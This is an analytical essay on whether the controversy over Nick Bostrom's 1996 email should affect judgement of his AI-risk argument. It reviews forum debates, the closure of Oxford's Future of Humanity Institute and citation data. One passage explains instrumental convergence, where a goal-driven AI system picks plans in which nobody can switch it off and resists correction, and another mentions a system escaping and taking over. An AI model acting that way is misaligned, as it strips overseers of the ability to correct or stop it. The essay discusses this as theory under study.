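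An argument's origin is sometimes relevant, though. When people cannot check a claim for themselves, they often rely on the author's testimony, so they have good reason to care whether the author is honest, competent and unbiased. A reader can check a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, but cannot check an expert's guess about the year 2050 in the same way.

A concept's origins also matter when it has an assumption built into it. Suppose people designed a test expecting one group to do better, and chose questions that confirmed it. Later researchers who used the test could repeat the error without sharing the prejudice. Knowing the test's history gives them a reason to look for such an error, though they still have to find it.

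Values are another case, because facts alone can't determine which problems deserve attention first. If a small group of similar people chose a field's priorities, they may have overlooked harms that mostly affect others, even if their factual claims were all true.

These considerations affect the steps of Bostrom's argument to different degrees:

| Step | Depends on trusting Bostrom? | Uses a contested idea of intelligence? | Depends on values? |
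|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may surpass humans in virtually every domain | No | A little | A little |
| The climb may be fast, and one project may pull far ahead | Partly | Yes | No |
| Intelligence and final goals can vary independently | No | Only as a definition | No |
| Most final goals give reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown | No | No | No |
| Safe goals are hard to choose | Partly | No | Partly |
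| AI risk deserves priority over other problems | Partly | No | Yes |

The last row is a practical conclusion that Bostrom draws partly from his views about the future. The other five rows are the premises of the book's main argument.

### The premises one by one

The premise that machines may surpass humans requires only that they come to do better than people at many particular tasks, such as programming, planning and persuasion. Researchers can test these separately, without ranking people. Choosing which tasks to count does involve values, and a different choice might change when people say that machines have reached superintelligence. But a machine that was better than people at acquiring power could be dangerous whether or not anyone called it superintelligent.

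The premise about speed is more vulnerable because it rests heavily on Bostrom's judgement. The email has some relevance to that judgement, mainly because he professed a liking for repugnant but correct statements, and less because of its claim about race. A reader could reasonably wonder whether someone who likes such statements would be too ready to accept a shocking argument about extinction. But he wrote the email as a student, 18 years before the book came out, and his reviewers had examined his reasoning about speed without knowing of the email. The email justifies reading the chapters on speed with a little extra care.

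Critics had better objections to the same premise. *Don't Fear the Reaper* appeared almost six years before Bostrom's apology, and its case against a rapid takeoff does not rely on his character. El Louadi argued in November 2025 that no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement, that attempts at it levelled off after a cycle or two, and that people had supplied every major new design. Part of that evidence is now out of date, because AI systems have since taken on a growing share of AI research. Even so, these were the right kind of objections, because new evidence about AI could strengthen or weaken them, but nothing learned about the email could.

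Bostrom was one of several people to defend a rapid climb. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also lists Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter and Yudkowsky. Critics could fairly object that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky belong to the same movements as Bostrom, so their agreement is not independent. Good's argument is the best evidence of independence, because he published it decades before the Extropians list existed. Having supporters doesn't make the premise true, though, and the review found little consensus about what would happen after people built AGI.

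The charge of eugenics fits the orthogonality thesis badly. Eugenicists tended to treat intelligence as a sign of a person's worth, whereas under Bostrom's thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness. Critics can correctly reply that his work on enhancement treats more intelligence as desirable, but his AI risk argument doesn't use that idea. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) uses evolutionary evidence to challenge the assumption that general intelligence is obviously valuable. If that challenge succeeds, it weakens the case for building AGI without weakening Bostrom's warning about it.

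The argument for instrumental convergence can be made without the word "intelligence". Suppose a company gives a software system a goal, the ability to make and carry out plans, and access to money and computers. Plans will usually fail if someone switches the system off halfway, so a system that reliably picks successful plans will tend to pick ones in which nobody does. If the goal differs slightly from what the company wanted, the company will have difficulty correcting it. None of these steps involves IQ, heredity or differences between people, and anyone can check them without knowing who Bostrom is. The best way to challenge them is to deny that future systems will pursue goals like this, as Eric Drexler did.

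Others recognized before Bostrom that safe goals are hard to choose. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who could not easily interfere with a machine should be sure that its purpose was the one they really wanted. Gebru and Torres reach the same problem by arguing that engineers can't test a system meant to do everything. Deciding whose wishes a machine should follow also depends on values. A group with narrow experience could overlook ways a machine might harm other people, so the critics' worry about who does this work is legitimate. But the risk of missing such harms makes safe goals harder to choose, which supports Bostrom's premise.

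### Whose harm comes first

The critics' case is strongest when it addresses Bostrom's priorities. In his 2002 paper, he counted a permanent failure to reach a posthuman stage as an existential disaster, even if humanity survived. People who don't want a posthuman future have no reason to agree. Globaia's digest also quotes his later remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" if it left humanity's long-term future intact. A person could accept every factual premise in *Superintelligence* and still reject this way of deciding whose suffering matters most.

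In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro use the TESCREAL thesis to make this sort of argument about AI safety research. They maintain that the field has roots in eugenics and has defined catastrophe in a way that excludes harm to Black people. They cite Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that other issues would stop mattering once everyone was extinct, and Geoffrey Hinton, who considers replacement by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

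To test the claim, they used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

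Some of that gap comes from the method. Silva gave each paper exactly one main category and counted research on discrimination as AI ethics, so a paper mainly about racial harm would usually be classed as ethics. Safety papers would then seem to leave out race even if the same researchers worked on both subjects. The very low numbers still suggest that safety researchers rarely connect their work with race. They don't show that eugenics is the reason, since ordinary academic specialisation could produce the same pattern. They are also no evidence about whether an AI system would resist shutdown.

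El Louadi also thinks that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harm, but blames surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting and selling data about people's behaviour. This argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's email or the history of eugenics. It could be true even if Bostrom is right about AI, because a company can use a sound warning to draw attention away from its own conduct.

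People can prioritize AI risk without sharing Bostrom's view of the long-run future. Human extinction would kill everyone now alive, including the people whom Silva says the field neglects, and Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence counts only existing people. The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh an uncertain disaster for everyone against harm that some groups already suffer. Companies can address both concerns. Silva finds that most AI developers' safety frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination, but the chipmaker Nvidia's framework covers unlawful discrimination "at scale", and the AI company Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

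## How allies and colleagues responded

Bostrom's colleagues and supporters mostly treated the email as a question of conduct. In early 2023 they argued in public about what he had written in 1996, how he had apologised and whether he should keep running the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), but they hardly mentioned his book *Superintelligence*.

Much of the argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a page titled *Bostrom apology* lists ten posts with 761 comments between them. Users vote on each post's score, and established users' votes count for more. The scores below are the ones the page showed about three years later. The people who wrote these posts don't represent effective altruism, let alone AI safety research. They chose to join an unpleasant argument, several of them under pseudonyms, and many researchers in the field never post there.

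### Condemning the email

On 12 January 2023, Hashim (2023) condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*. He was writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. His one-paragraph statement began by saying that the movement rests on the belief that "all people count equally".

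The statement scored only 12 and drew 155 comments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he had rarely felt so badly represented by CEA. He complained that readers couldn't tell whether CEA was condemning the email or the apology, since Hashim had linked to neither. He thought what Bostrom said in the apology was quite reasonable. An anonymous user noted that the statement's opening sentence seemed to accuse Bostrom of thinking that Black people count for less, which he had never said.

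Hashim apologised on 20 January. He had drafted the paragraph, the movement's most official condemnation, as a quote for journalists, and he now thought that posting it on the forum had been a mistake. He had meant to condemn only the 1996 email, which Bostrom had already repudiated, and had not meant to suggest that Bostrom thought some people counted for less.

CEA had wanted to reassure people that effective altruism wasn't racist, but within a day the movement's members were debating whether their belief in equality depended on facts about human minds, and many of the comments were not about Bostrom. Habryka denied that equality was a core belief of effective altruism. He wrote that he valued people roughly equally because their capacities for happiness and suffering seem to differ little between populations, and that the movement would face a real moral dilemma if they differed a lot.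 Another user, Amber Dawn, replied that people count equally if the same improvement in wellbeing matters as much for one person as for another. By that standard, a health programme can favour a child over an old man because the child has more years to lose, not because the child's happiness is worth more. Voters slightly preferred Dawn's comment, by 187 to 177, and Hashim said that CEA had meant equality in Dawn's sense.

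### Judging the apology

Habiba Banu's response had the highest score of any post on the list, at 231. She thought the view in the email was wrong "in a harmful and reckless way", and noted that American eugenics programmes had sterilised about 60,000 people. But she also wrote that people may sometimes say things online that are plain wrong, and she objected more to Bostrom's failure to take responsibility in 2023 than to the original email.

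Banu also came closer than most to criticising how Bostrom thinks. She wrote that someone who deliberately shuts out empathy will have "a massive blindspot" in their reasoning. She was writing about race and intelligence, and did not apply the point to AI.

A user called titotal wrote in *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?* that people should judge an apology by how well it apologises, not by whether it is accurate, and that Bostrom's was one of the worst titotal had ever seen. By titotal's count, Bostrom apologised in one of nine paragraphs and spent five on his current views about race, intelligence, genetics and eugenics. In titotal's view, reading the apology aloud to an average Black person would have shown him the problem.

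Yet titotal did not think Bostrom had said anything false about genes. When commenters on a later post argued over the causes of the racial gap in IQ scores, titotal wrote that Bostrom had left the question open, which was fair. titotal added that the gap between Black and white Americans was 9 to 15 points, and that in one study adoption out of poverty had raised children's scores by 12 to 18 points. So differences in environment can be large enough to explain the whole gap. But titotal thought Bostrom should have been forcefully anti-racist, because racists had since used the affair to recruit.

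Violet Hour, another forum user, described the trouble with the email as a "missing mood". Violet Hour argued that decent people would be careful if they had to report a finding that effective altruists were more racist, stupid and ugly than others, and would not announce that they liked the sentence. Violet Hour would not want someone who wrote like that to lead an institute concerned with humanity's future, but declined to judge Bostrom in 2023 by an email from 1996. Violet Hour instead criticized him for never having explained how he had changed since then.

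Others were satisfied. A commenter on the *Linkpost* thread called the email horrible but thought the apology "seems reasonable". The user who started the thread was much more worried, and feared that people would now doubt the movement's leaders and, by extension, its "intellectual foundations". This was one of the few suggestions of harm to the ideas, but the user was predicting that people would lose confidence in them and didn't point to any idea that now looked weaker.

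### Defending Bostrom's honesty

The most popular defence was by Cinera, a Nigerian user who was training to work in AI safety. Cinera first titled it *I support Bostrom*, but changed this to *My Thoughts on Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* after a commenter complained that the original title encouraged people to take sides. The affair had slightly raised Cinera's opinion of Bostrom, because Bostrom had not given up his "epistemic integrity" by professing more acceptable views than he held. Cinera thought this honesty was especially valuable in someone planning for the future of humanity.

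Cinera praised Bostrom for standing by an unpopular view, but also wrote that Bostrom did not endorse the contents of the email, either when he sent it or since. If that is right, the apology took less courage, and Cinera could fairly credit Bostrom only with refusing to say that genes play no part, when saying so would have made his life easier.

Another Black commenter told Cinera that most Black people they had discussed it with were deeply hurt, and asked whether anyone would praise a Holocaust denier's integrity. Cinera agreed that the post gave only one person's view. A different commenter thought less of Bostrom as a "grand strategist for humanity" if this was the best apology he could honestly write. Cinera had drawn the opposite conclusion about Bostrom's judgement from the same apology.

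Ives Parr went further in *Criticizing Bostrom Stifles Honest Discussions and Encourages More Attacks*, arguing that Bostrom had nothing to apologise for. Parr wrote that if effective altruists publicly condemned their leading figures over old messages, hostile people would look for more such messages and everyone else would become less frank. This is a reasonable worry about incentives. Parr also argued that if Bostrom is right about existential risk, attacks on people working on human survival are "unfathomably harmful".

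Parr argued that people should leave Bostrom alone because his theory was important, while some critics made the opposite mistake of doubting the theory because of Bostrom's faults. A theory can be correct even if its author deserves criticism, and many other people can carry on the work. Parr then spent much of the post recommending genetic enhancement to raise intelligence, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone who suspected a link between Bostrom's circle and eugenics. The post got no comments and a score of −2.

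More careful writers also argued for open discussion. One, who has Asperger's, feared that effective altruism would drive out people who find it hard to avoid giving offence. Another, writing anonymously, called the email needlessly offensive but opposed professional sanctions against Bostrom, including any refusal to cite his work where it was relevant. Hardly anyone else in these discussions considered how the affair should affect the use of his research.

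### Whether he should lead FHI

*Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* (2023), an anonymous post, appeared on 4 March, about seven weeks after the Centre for Effective Altruism's statement. It praised Bostrom's research, saying that *Superintelligence* had "put AI risk squarely onto the agenda", and called for him to stay at Oxford and write more. But it argued that he had been a poor director even before the apology, going through five to ten administrators because he micromanaged them. It also argued that the apology showed he lacked the tact for the job, since he had apparently published it without asking a colleague or a communications professional to read it.

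The author also argued that the apology had damaged FHI's relations with the university, its staff, its funders and its collaborators. The most concrete evidence was about staff. Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time researcher in FHI's biosecurity group, had just resigned, citing the director's "careless attitude" to social justice and "basic human decency". The email affair therefore probably led at least one researcher to leave FHI, though not one who worked on AI. As evidence about funders, the author cited tweets in which Dustin Moskovitz, who funds FHI's largest donor, said that people must discuss such topics with great care. The author also noted that the donor counts inclusiveness among its values. A commenter pointed out that this was not evidence that anyone would stop funding the institute.

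Two former FHI staff members replied to the post under their own names. Miles, who had worked there for two years, broadly agreed with it. He called Bostrom's failure to have the apology checked "pretty disqualifying" in a leader, even before considering its content. He had benefited from Bostrom's work and owed him a job, and he found the reply stressful to write. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then acting director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had already tweeted his disappointment that Bostrom had not clearly disavowed race science. In his reply, he took no side on the directorship but wrote that nobody else could have created FHI. He added that he had never heard racist views there and would have left if he had. He suggested appointing a co-director with real authority.

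Peter Wildeford, who ran the research organisation Rethink Priorities, was grateful for much of Bostrom's research but thought FHI was "basically dead" under his leadership. Another commenter had once wanted Bostrom to go, but now thought he should stay for a while so that nobody would think he had given in to bullying. Somebody replied that it was indefensible to keep a director on "just to prove a point". Another commenter wrote that several people had said Bostrom might have considered stepping down before the apology but had since become less likely to. If this hearsay is right, the affair made it harder to put someone else in charge of FHI's management, which was one of the plans for rescuing the institute.

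Habryka defended Bostrom most fully. He thought FHI was valuable because it followed ideas wherever they led, including frightening or taboo ones, and that Bostrom was the main reason it could do so. He trusted FHI's research more because its leaders spent so little effort on their public image. Thirteen months before Oxford closed FHI, he wrote that if it could no longer work like that inside the university, Bostrom should close it and start again elsewhere rather than hand it to someone else.

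Habryka's defence also links Bostrom's character to his work, since he took Bostrom's indifference to appearances as a sign of intellectual honesty. But Braden, a commenter on the same post, argued that Bostrom presents himself as someone who understands what humanity will need, so if people suspect racism in that understanding, "his thinking cannot be applied to anything". Braden expected Bostrom to have to leave Oxford and thought his work was "potentially over".

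Braden's argument is stronger against Bostrom's advice on what humanity should value than against his account of how a machine might behave. Braden didn't distinguish between the two or discuss any step of the book's argument.

The table covers the four highest-scoring posts that took a position, CEA's statement, the post that linked to the apology and the lowest-scoring post.

| Post | Score | Comments | What it mainly judges | On Bostrom's ideas about AI risk |
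|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banu | 231 | 53 | The email's claim and the apology | Nothing |
| Cinera | 156 | 35 | His honesty in the apology | Nothing |
| titotal | 151 | 48 | The quality of the apology | Nothing |
| *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* | 97 | 94 | His fitness to lead | Praises the book's influence |
| *Linkpost* | 15 | 96 | The apology and its effect on the movement | Nothing specific |
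| Hashim | 12 | 155 | The 1996 words | Nothing |
| Parr | −2 | 0 | The conduct of his critics | Calls attacks harmful if he is right about existential risk |

Only two of the seven posts refer to his work on AI, and neither assesses whether his argument is correct.

### After the closure

When FHI closed in April 2024, its friends mourned it as a place to work. Toby Ord organised a pub trip that staff call the institute's "wake". According to Ough, Ord said in his eulogy that FHI had far outlasted its initial three years of funding, that its offspring were alive and well, and that perhaps it was all right if nothing replaced it. Lewis Hammond mainly felt grateful to have been around such thoughtful people. Fin Moorhouse, Ord's former research assistant, pointed out how much of the field's vocabulary seemed to have come from FHI's whiteboards. Some admirers set one of Bostrom's poems about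 the institute to dance music, and others proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley.

Commenters on LessWrong reacted similarly. One called the closure tragic but long inevitable, and couldn't think of an influential idea from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which works on some of the same topics. Another joked that in a thousand years people might remember Oxford only because FHI had been there. Commenters mostly blamed the university's bureaucracy, or FHI's attempt to grow too fast, rather than the email.

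Some people who knew FHI's work were less admiring. Carla Cremer, the former research scholar who had criticised Bostrom's leadership, told Ough that a good part of its research was low quality and perhaps harmful. She objected to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks when the same institutions and incentives produce many of them. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thought the picture of one system escaping and taking over the world was out of date, since AI seemed to be developing into many systems. He added that calling the older view a mistake would be harsh, and that the technology might yet change direction.

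Baum's institute put out a statement on race and intelligence after Bostrom's apology. When Baum later judged the theory, he evidently saw no need to settle that matter first. He relied on how AI was developing and credited Bostrom with backing up his fame with serious research.

At the end of April, the Guardian published a long article on FHI under a headline that quoted Émile Torres's phrase "eugenics on steroids". It attacked the ideas as well as Bostrom himself, which gave allies a reason to defend the ideas, but the few who discussed it on the Effective Altruism Forum barely tried. One dismissed the article as loosely connected anecdotes that would persuade nobody. Another guessed, without opening it, that it would cite Torres or Timnit Gebru. A third was alarmed and wanted somebody credible to write a rebuttal that would point to Ord's frugal life and large donations, although the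 character under attack was Bostrom's.

The user who had posted the article separated the ideas from a person associated with them by quoting the podcaster Sam Harris, who had said the case for taking existential risk seriously "still stands". But Harris was talking about the fraud at Sam Bankman-Fried's company, not Bostrom's email.

Allies therefore mourned an institution in 2024, having argued in 2023 over a person. At neither time did many of them defend the theory.

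### Why the book hardly came up

Allies were silent about the orthogonality thesis largely because people discussing an apology or a resignation have no particular reason to bring it up, and few of the critics they were answering had attacked it. Allies may also have thought that the argument should be judged separately from its author, or they may have avoided a subject that could damage them.

There was certainly some fear. The user who started the *Linkpost* thread knew people who worried about their careers if they stayed associated with the movement. A psychology professor advised effective altruists to treat research on race and intelligence as hazardous information. One commenter said CEA's media policy barred employees from discussing controversial issues without permission, and another urged Bostrom's supporters to back him in private because they probably couldn't do so openly.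 In the argument over his directorship, a commenter claimed that everyone they knew who had recently worked at FHI wanted him to go but was uncomfortable saying so. (A research scholar who had been there from 2018 to 2020 had never heard anyone say it.)

But these people were afraid to talk about race or Bostrom's job. None of them said they would stop discussing his book or the danger from AI.

Other writing by allies suggests they thought the case for AI risk could stand without Bostrom. In another short post, Violet Hour argued in three steps that advanced AI will cause human extinction: people will build superhuman systems with goals, those goals would be fatal to humanity if realised, and the systems could realise them. Violet Hour gave these steps rough probabilities of 98%, 7% and 83%, which multiply to about 6%. The second figure is low because Violet Hour doubted that systems trained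 on human writing would have such alien goals. Violet Hour had criticised the email harshly, but here looked for weak premises without considering who had first proposed them.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom was angry with Bostrom when he wrote *Full speed ahead!* (2026), which attacks Bostrom's paper on the best time to launch superintelligence. Haggstrom thought that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of humanity. He accused Bostrom of a "shockingly elitist mindset" for not mentioning consent. He could easily have brought up the email at that point, but he did not. He also said that Bostrom might be among his top three influences on AI, and he rebuked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for brushing aside the theory of instrumental convergence,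 which he credited partly to Bostrom. Because he praised Bostrom so prominently, he was probably not trying to keep the theory clear of the scandal.

On LessWrong, a commenter on the same paper wrote that they would "normally be wary of criticizing" anything by one of the earliest and clearest thinkers on AI risk, but objected that Bostrom had left out futures worse than extinction, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. In 2026, this reader still gave an argument more credit because it was Bostrom's. Some allies may have kept quiet about the book because they had never stopped trusting him.

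Writers who discuss AI risk in detail seem to have gone on judging Bostrom's argument by its premises. Organisations and their spokespeople are more likely to have avoided him, because they have donors and recruits to think about and can easily make the case for AI safety without mentioning him.

Better evidence would come from comparing what the same writers and organisations published before and after January 2023. If they kept using instrumental convergence and crediting Steve Omohundro for his earlier version, but stopped crediting Bostrom, they were probably avoiding Bostrom's name. If they stopped crediting both men at the same rate, the idea had probably just become common knowledge. Reading lists for newcomers to AI safety would also help, especially where the editors recorded why they removed *Superintelligence*, because a book from 2014 may simply have become dated. Researchers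 could also report in an anonymous survey whether they had ever left Bostrom out of a paper, talk or grant application because of the email.

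## Whether scholars cited the book less afterwards

The best evidence of whether researchers cited *Superintelligence* less after January 2023 would be the number of citations it received in each year from 2019 to 2026. The totals that people usually quote for Bostrom don't separate citations by book and year, so they can't show whether this happened. Studies of other scandals suggest that any drop was small, perhaps a few per cent, and AI research has grown so quickly that a drop of that size would be hard to see.

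### What the totals count

Bostrom's 2025 CV lists more than 31,000 academic citations for all his work. An older biography from a speakers' agency, Seoul Speakers' *Speaker Invitation Inquiry*, lists more than 13,000 and an h-index of 44, meaning 44 of his publications had at least 44 citations each. The biography is undated, but it calls *Superintelligence* a bestseller, so it must have been written after the book came out in 2014.

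Bostrom therefore gained about 18,000 citations between the two documents, but they don't show how many of these came after the apology. The totals also cover some 200 publications, on subjects as different as human enhancement and the idea that people may be living in a simulation. They could have kept rising even if nobody had cited *Superintelligence* again. Because they are cumulative, they wouldn't have fallen even if scholars had stopped citing Bostrom altogether in January 2023.

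Other sources give very different numbers:

| Source | Date | What it counts | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Speakers | Undated, 2014 or later | All his work | More than 13,000 |
| Bostrom | 2025 | All his work | More than 31,000 |
| Rankless | May 2025 | 47 papers | About 2,900 |
| Rankless | June 2026 | 47 papers | About 3,100 |
| AcademicInfluence.com | Undated | *Superintelligence* only | 611 |

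Rankless' *Nick Bostrom* is a profile based on OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications. Its citation total is about a tenth of the one in his CV, partly because it covers fewer works and counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited. A citation in a new paper may therefore take years to appear. Between the two dates, the Rankless total rose by about 200, though rounding means the rise could be anywhere from 100 to 300. People were clearly still citing Bostrom, but both totals date from after the apology, so they can't show whether people were citing him less than before.

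The only citation count for the book itself, 611, is from AcademicInfluence.com, a site that ranks scholars. The newest works on its *Nick Bostrom* page date from 2022, so the count may well be older than the apology. The page also wrongly credits Bostrom with a paper on the damage caused by fracture fluid and with *Taking superintelligence seriously*, which is Miles Brundage's review of the book. It has separate entries for an excerpt from *Superintelligence* and for what looks like an advertisement for a free PDF, so some of the book's citations could be attached to the wrong entry.

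Databases also give different citation counts for the same work. Bostrom's 2005 article on the history of transhumanist thought has 447 citations on AcademicInfluence.com and 116 on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers. PhilArchive lists *Superintelligence* as a volume that Bostrom edited in 2003. Comparing one database's count from before the apology with another's from afterwards would mostly measure the difference between the databases.

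A single database with yearly figures would avoid that problem. According to OpenAlex's *Work object*, a page of technical documentation, each record includes the number of citations a work received in each of the last ten years, which is long enough to compare the four years before the apology with the years since. Researchers would first have to combine any separate records of the book, then account for the growth of AI research.

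### Why a rising count can hide a penalty

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 40 days before the date on Bostrom's apology. Research on AI then grew very quickly, so a well-known book about its dangers would probably have been cited more in 2024 than in 2022, whatever its author had done. A rise in yearly citations of *Superintelligence* would therefore not by itself rule out harm from the scandal.

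Citation share corrects for this by dividing the book's citations by the size of its field:

citation share = citations to the book in a year ÷ papers published in the field that year

The citation penalty is the percentage by which the share is below what it would have been without the scandal. In the invented example below, the field doubles in size and the scandal reduces the book's citations by 5.25%, the average reduction in a study of scientists accused of sexual misconduct.

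| | Before | After, without a penalty | After, with a 5.25% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the field | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Citations to the book | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,895 |
| Citation share | 10% | 10% | 9.475% |

The book received 105 fewer citations a year than it would have without the scandal, but its yearly count still rose by almost 90%. Someone who looked only at the count would think that Bostrom's reputation had improved.

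Using the share requires an accurate measure of the field. If the field in the example had really grown by 90%, the expected number of citations without a scandal would be 1,900, and the penalty would almost disappear. A 5% error in counting the field's papers is enough to hide a loss of this size or create a false one.

This field is difficult to measure so exactly. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) found 3,437 documents in OpenAlex that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The literature grew by an average of about 23% a year, from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. At that rate, a book that kept a constant share of the field would make up for a 5.25% loss in about three months.

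Their figures are less useful for calculating a citation share. They downloaded the data on 3 July 2024, so 2023 is the only complete year after the apology, and researchers must have written some of that year's papers before hearing of the email. The search also picked up documents that use "existential risk" in another sense, and missed AI research that doesn't use either phrase. The yearly numbers dipped in 2020, perhaps because researchers had turned to Covid-19. Anyone who started from 2020 would overestimate the field's later growth, and could mistake part of that error for a citation penalty.

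*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the AI safety literature, found that the number of publications had been increasing since 2016, before ChatGPT was released, and assumed that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. A fair comparison would therefore have to allow for this earlier trend as well as the jump after ChatGPT.

Even if the book's share were measured perfectly, it could fall without anyone avoiding the book. Many of the newer papers are about the behaviour of particular AI models and may not need to cite a philosophical book from 2014. Suppose the field in the example doubled, but the added papers were only half as likely as the old ones to cite *Superintelligence*. The book would get 1,500 citations, and its share would fall by 25%, almost five times the penalty in the example.

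The field's vocabulary and reading have changed too. El Louadi observes that technical papers now tend to use terms such as "frontier AI" rather than older ones like "ultraintelligence". People who want to cite the case for AI catastrophe can choose a more recent book, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Comparing *Superintelligence* with similar books would help to separate the scandal's effect from the effects of these other changes. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) also deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and neither author was at FHI. If all three books lost citation share at a similar rate after 2022, the scandal probably had little to do with it. If *Superintelligence* lost share clearly faster than the others, and had not been doing so before 2023, it would be more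 likely that the scandal reduced its citations. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) would be a worse comparison, because Ord worked at FHI and any damage to Bostrom's reputation might have spread to him.

The count would still vary by chance. A book expected to get 2,000 citations a year will often get about 45 more or fewer (the square root of 2,000), or about 2%. In a database that records only 100 a year, the same calculation gives 10%, about twice the effect in question. Real counts usually vary more than this, since a few very active authors can account for many of the citations. Jehn and colleagues report that a small group of authors wrote many of the articles on global catastrophic risk, so the book's count could change noticeably if a few people cited it more or less often.

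### What happened to citations after other scandals

Two recent studies have measured how scandals affect citations. Both include scholars whose alleged misconduct, like Bostrom's email, was separate from the quality of their research.

The larger study is *Allegations of Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research* (2023), by Widmann, Rose and Chugunova, economists at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. They followed 212 scientists at American research universities who had faced public allegations of sexual misconduct that led to a finding against them, an admission, a settlement or their departure between 1998 and 2019. They compared each of the 10,697 articles these scientists had published beforehand with up to ten others from the same issue of the same journal.

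Comparing the accused scientist's article with others in the same issue deals with much of the problem of growth. The articles are equally old and usually in the same area, so a boom in that area should raise citations to all of them. If the accused scientist's article then falls behind, growth is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers also found no sign that citations to the articles had been diverging before the allegations.

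On average, the earlier work of accused scientists received 5.25% fewer citations a year than it would have if it had kept pace with the comparison articles. The loss was about 4.1% over the first five years and did not seem to fade. It varied greatly with who was citing the work and with its field:

| Citations | Change after the allegations |
|---|---|
| All | −5.25% |
| From papers with a former co-author of the accused among their authors | −28.74% |
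| From papers by co-authors of former co-authors | −7.98% |
| From papers by more distant researchers | −0.72% (not statistically significant) |
| To articles in male-dominated fields | −0.81% (not statistically significant) |
| To articles in other fields | −5.73% |

Widmann and colleagues concluded that researchers mostly hear about misconduct from their peers. Newspaper coverage made hardly any difference to citations, which fell by 5.32% in cases that a major American newspaper had reported and by 5.39% in the rest. Among papers with a former co-author of the accused on the team, citations fell by 38.53% when the first author was a man, about twice as much as when the first author was a woman. Widmann and colleagues suggest that men close to the accused felt a stronger need to show that they had not tolerated the behaviour.

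These percentages come from the 2023 version of the study. The abstract of the final version, *Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research* (2025), describes the same pattern. That version covers 210 scientists, according to the institute's announcement, *Does the Scientific Community Sanction Sexual Misconduct?* (Rion, 2025).

The smaller study, *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* (Maimone, Appel and colleagues, 2025), compared 15 scholars accused of sexual misconduct with 15 accused of scientific misconduct, such as inventing data. It matched each with five scholars of similar rank, subject and citation total whom nobody had accused. Removing eight who turned out to have retracted papers left 142 controls. The data covered 31,941 articles and books, for up to ten years before the accusation and three years after it.

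After the accusations of sexual misconduct, a scholar's publications each lost about two citations a year compared with the controls' publications. For scientific misconduct, the loss was about 0.7 citations a year, too small to distinguish from chance with so few scholars. The difference between the two groups was clear only for publications with seven or fewer authors, where readers are more likely to connect the work with the accused person. These results are in citations per publication, so they can't be compared directly with the 5.25% in the other study.

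Scholars might react less to invented data than to behaviour unrelated to the research, which seems odd. The finding may partly reflect the size of the sample, because earlier studies cited by Widmann and colleagues found that a retraction reduced citations to scientists' other work by 6.9% to 10.8%. The evidence that sexual misconduct reduces citations is stronger, since both studies found this effect using different databases and comparisons.

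Maimone and colleagues also asked 240 academics whether they would cite articles by people accused of misconduct. On a scale from 1 (definitely not cite) to 7 (definitely cite), the average was 4.42 for an article by someone accused of sexual harassment and 2.39 for one by someone accused of inventing data. If they had to choose between two equally relevant articles, 85% said they would cite the one by the person accused of harassment. But in the citation data, citations fell more after accusations of harassment than after accusations of inventing data. Either the academics were wrong about their own behaviour or they didn't want to admit it. A survey asking AI researchers whether they had avoided citing Bostrom could mislead for the same reasons.

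### How far these findings apply to Bostrom

The email differs from sexual misconduct in ways that should make the citation penalty smaller. Bostrom wrote it as a student, more than 26 years before most of his readers heard of it. It was an offensive statement to a mailing list, whereas many of the accused scientists had harassed particular people. Bostrom apologised, and Oxford accepted that he was sincere. About 60% of the accused scientists resigned or lost their jobs, but he kept his professorship until the year his institute closed. Researchers therefore had less reason to think that citing him would condone continuing harm.

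Bostrom's former co-authors also seem to have reacted differently from those in Widmann's study, who made by far the largest cuts. Anders Sandberg defended Bostrom in public, and both Sandberg and Toby Ord were still commenting on Bostrom's drafts in 2025, so they are unlikely to be removing him from their references. Even if they were, the book's total would barely change, because so many people who never worked with him cite it. If former co-authors supplied 2% of its citations, a 28.74% cut by all of them would lower the total by less than 0.6%.

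Automatic records can also misidentify Bostrom's co-authors, which makes it harder to measure their behaviour. Rankless lists the philosopher Keith Frankish as one, apparently because he co-edited a handbook containing one of Bostrom's chapters.

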